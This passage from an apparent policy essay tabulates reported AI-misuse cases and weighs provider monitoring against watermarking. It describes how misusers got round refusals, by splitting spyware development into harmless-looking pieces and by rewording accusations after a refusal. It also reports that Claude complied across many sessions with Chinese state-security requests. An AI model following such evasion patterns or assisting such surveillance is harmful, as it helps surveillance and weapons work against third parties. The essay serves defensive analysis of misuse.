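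| Intrusion | French-speaking hacktivist | – | Doubtful | Yes | – |
| Influence | Radio in the Central African Republic | Yes | Yes | – | Doubtful |
| Influence | French agency's false news sites | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Influence | Malaysian election platform | Yes | Yes | – | Doubtful |
| Influence | Russian state media staff | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Influence | Iranian propaganda offices | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
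| Influence | Bangladeshi fake news | Doubtful | – | Yes | – |
| Influence | Exiled Iranian opposition | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Influence | Kenyan political tweets | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Influence | Emirati campaign at the UN | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Surveillance | Commercial profiling of Iranians | Doubtful | Doubtful | – | – |
| Surveillance | Recruiting informants in Syria | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | – |
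| Surveillance | Files on religious leaders | – | – | Doubtful | – |
| Surveillance | Chinese police and state security | – | – | Yes | – |
| Surveillance | Chinese briefings on foreign news | – | – | Doubtful | – |
| Surveillance | Iranian browser extension | – | Yes | Doubtful | – |
| Surveillance | Malian phone monitoring | – | – | – | – |
| Surveillance | Iranian profiling of Israelis | – | – | Doubtful | – |
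| Surveillance | Iranian tracking of US ships | – | – | Doubtful | – |
| Surveillance | Iranian spyware | – | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Weapons | Guided rockets in Yemen | – | – | Doubtful | Yes |
| Weapons | Chinese anti-torpedo system | – | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Weapons | Russian drone swarm | – | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Weapons | Chinese radar-jamming software | – | – | Doubtful | Doubtful |
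| Weapons | Russian purchasing network | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Weapons | Chinese study of microwave weapons | – | – | Doubtful | – |
| Biology | Mosquito-borne virus | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Bird flu | – | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Biology | Poxvirus | Doubtful | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Biology | Venoms | – | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Biology | Toxins | – | – | Yes | Doubtful |
| Fraud | Dating apps | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
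| All | Clear cases | 8 | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| All | Clear and doubtful cases | 12 | 17 | 28 | 13 |

Only 8 of the 36 operations clearly hid their use of AI from an audience. Seven were influence operations, and the other was the dating-app studio. Including every doubtful case would raise the total to a third.

The evidence supports the rival hypothesis better for identity than for purpose. Misusers hid their identity or location from Anthropic in between 16 and 28 operations, but clearly hid their purpose in only 4. If the doubtful cases are counted, they hid their purpose about as often as they hid AI use from an audience.

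Even the result for identity is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic blocks users in whole countries. Someone in China who wants help with a cover letter also has to hide their location. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group building the Russian drone swarm, and the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Much of what the table counts as hiding from Anthropic may therefore be what anyone in those countries has to do to use Claude.

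A provider's report also contains only what the provider detected and chose to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse." This probably distorts some columns more than others. A user who plainly states a harmful purpose is easier to catch than one with a good cover story, so the count of hidden purposes is probably too low. Anthropic says everyone in its surveillance cases tried to get around controls meant to detect misuse, but it usually doesn't explain how. Students who hand in essays written by Claude don't appear in the report, though they would all belong in the first column.

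The number of cases a company reports also depends on how hard it looks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that Anthropic's figures for banned accounts reflect its spending on safety tools. The public AI Incident Database (2026) describes its entries as a fraction of what happens. The table counts each operation once, so a system monitoring 25 million SIM cards in Mali counts as much as a batch of Kenyan tweets that reached almost nobody.

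The table leaves out competitors that tried to copy Claude, because the main victim there was Anthropic. They used thousands of false accounts, so including them would have made the rival hypothesis look stronger. In one of these cases, according to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. The customers knew they were using AI, but not which one. A watermark that identified Claude could have exposed the switch, but a label saying only "AI-generated" would not have.

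### What a provider can do that a mark cannot

A stranger can learn from a mark that AI made something. The provider knows that already, and can see what the user asked for, what else the account has done and sometimes who is paying. A reader with a perfect detector would have learned that AI wrote the articles on the French agency's 70 news sites, but Anthropic could also connect all 70 sites to one account.

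Users also tell the model things they would not tell the public. The Iranian propaganda staff used foreign phone numbers and disguised their connections when they signed up, but then repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and jobs in conversation with Claude.

A provider can refuse a request before any harmful content exists. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Refusals are less reliable when a user divides a project into innocent-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the developer of the Iranian spyware, but it was less consistent when the developer divided the work this way.

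Bans shut down an operation's accounts, but the operation often soon returns with new ones. After Anthropic banned the platform that served the virus researchers, its operator was back within days. Companies therefore look for patterns of behavior that connect a new account to a banned one, and Anthropic can require users it finds suspicious to verify their identity.

Providers can also warn each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of the dating apps. This helps because one company often sees only part of an operation. The dating-app studio, for example, used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) makes the same point about a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model.

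All of this except refusal depends on keeping records. The virus researchers' platform accessed Claude through a service that stored no conversations, so investigators had less to examine. Anthropic now argues that it can't safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities without keeping some data.

### Aaronson's objection to searching the logs

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson considered a simpler alternative to watermarking. OpenAI could store everything GPT wrote and let anyone with a suspicious text check whether it was in the database. He objected that the answers might reveal how other people were using GPT. For example, a manager could paste in an anonymous complaint and learn that someone had asked GPT for help writing it. A watermark avoids this problem because nobody has to store the conversation.

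Aaronson also pointed out that a match doesn't always prove the text came from GPT. GPT has surely listed the first hundred prime numbers for somebody, but many people have listed them without it. He accepted that a company might have to search such a database anyway in serious cases involving law enforcement.

His privacy objection applies to a service that answers questions from outsiders. When a provider investigates its own users, outsiders learn nothing unless the provider tells them, but its staff may read private conversations, including those of people they wrongly suspect. The records can also expose people who never chose that provider. One Moonshot customer, an engineer, revealed several Chinese companies' internal code and working passwords in requests that ended up at Anthropic. The engineer thought the requests went only to Kimi.

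This intrusion on privacy becomes more serious the longer a company keeps its records and the more people can search them. It seems easier to justify for a suspected weapons program than for a term paper suspected of being AI-written, where a watermark would reveal AI use much less intrusively.

### Users who have nothing to hide from a provider

Some misusers state their purpose openly. The Chinese contractor who summarized foreign news told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government. The Emirati operator's standing instructions described an operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide. A purchasing manager in Moscow had Claude write briefings that described his plan as a way around European trade controls.

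These users may have been honest with the model because they didn't expect anyone to read the conversations. They may also have found that it did what they asked without a cover story. In one of the Chinese police and state security cases, Anthropic admits that Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

Other requests look harmless even when the user doesn't lie. The same purchasing manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as any purchasing manager might. Only the whole series of requests showed that he was trying to get restricted goods into Russia. A provider that judges each request separately will miss this kind of misuse.

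With an open-weight model, there may be no provider to keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. Li and colleagues found that whenever reports identified the tool behind a fake nude, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. Some of the users Anthropic caught also had local models, including the developer of the Chinese radar-jamming software, who ran one alongside Claude.

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A provider that blocks a dangerous new ability may therefore delay determined users by only a few months. The delay could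 be longer, because the estimate is based on general performance rather than a particular skill, and because large models need expensive hardware. The lag hardly matters to scammers who only need a translator, because open models could already translate well.

Switching to an open-weight model removes the need to hide anything from a provider, but it doesn't change what the victim has to believe. If the dating-app studio had run its personas on its own computers, it would still have had to convince its customers that they were talking to people.
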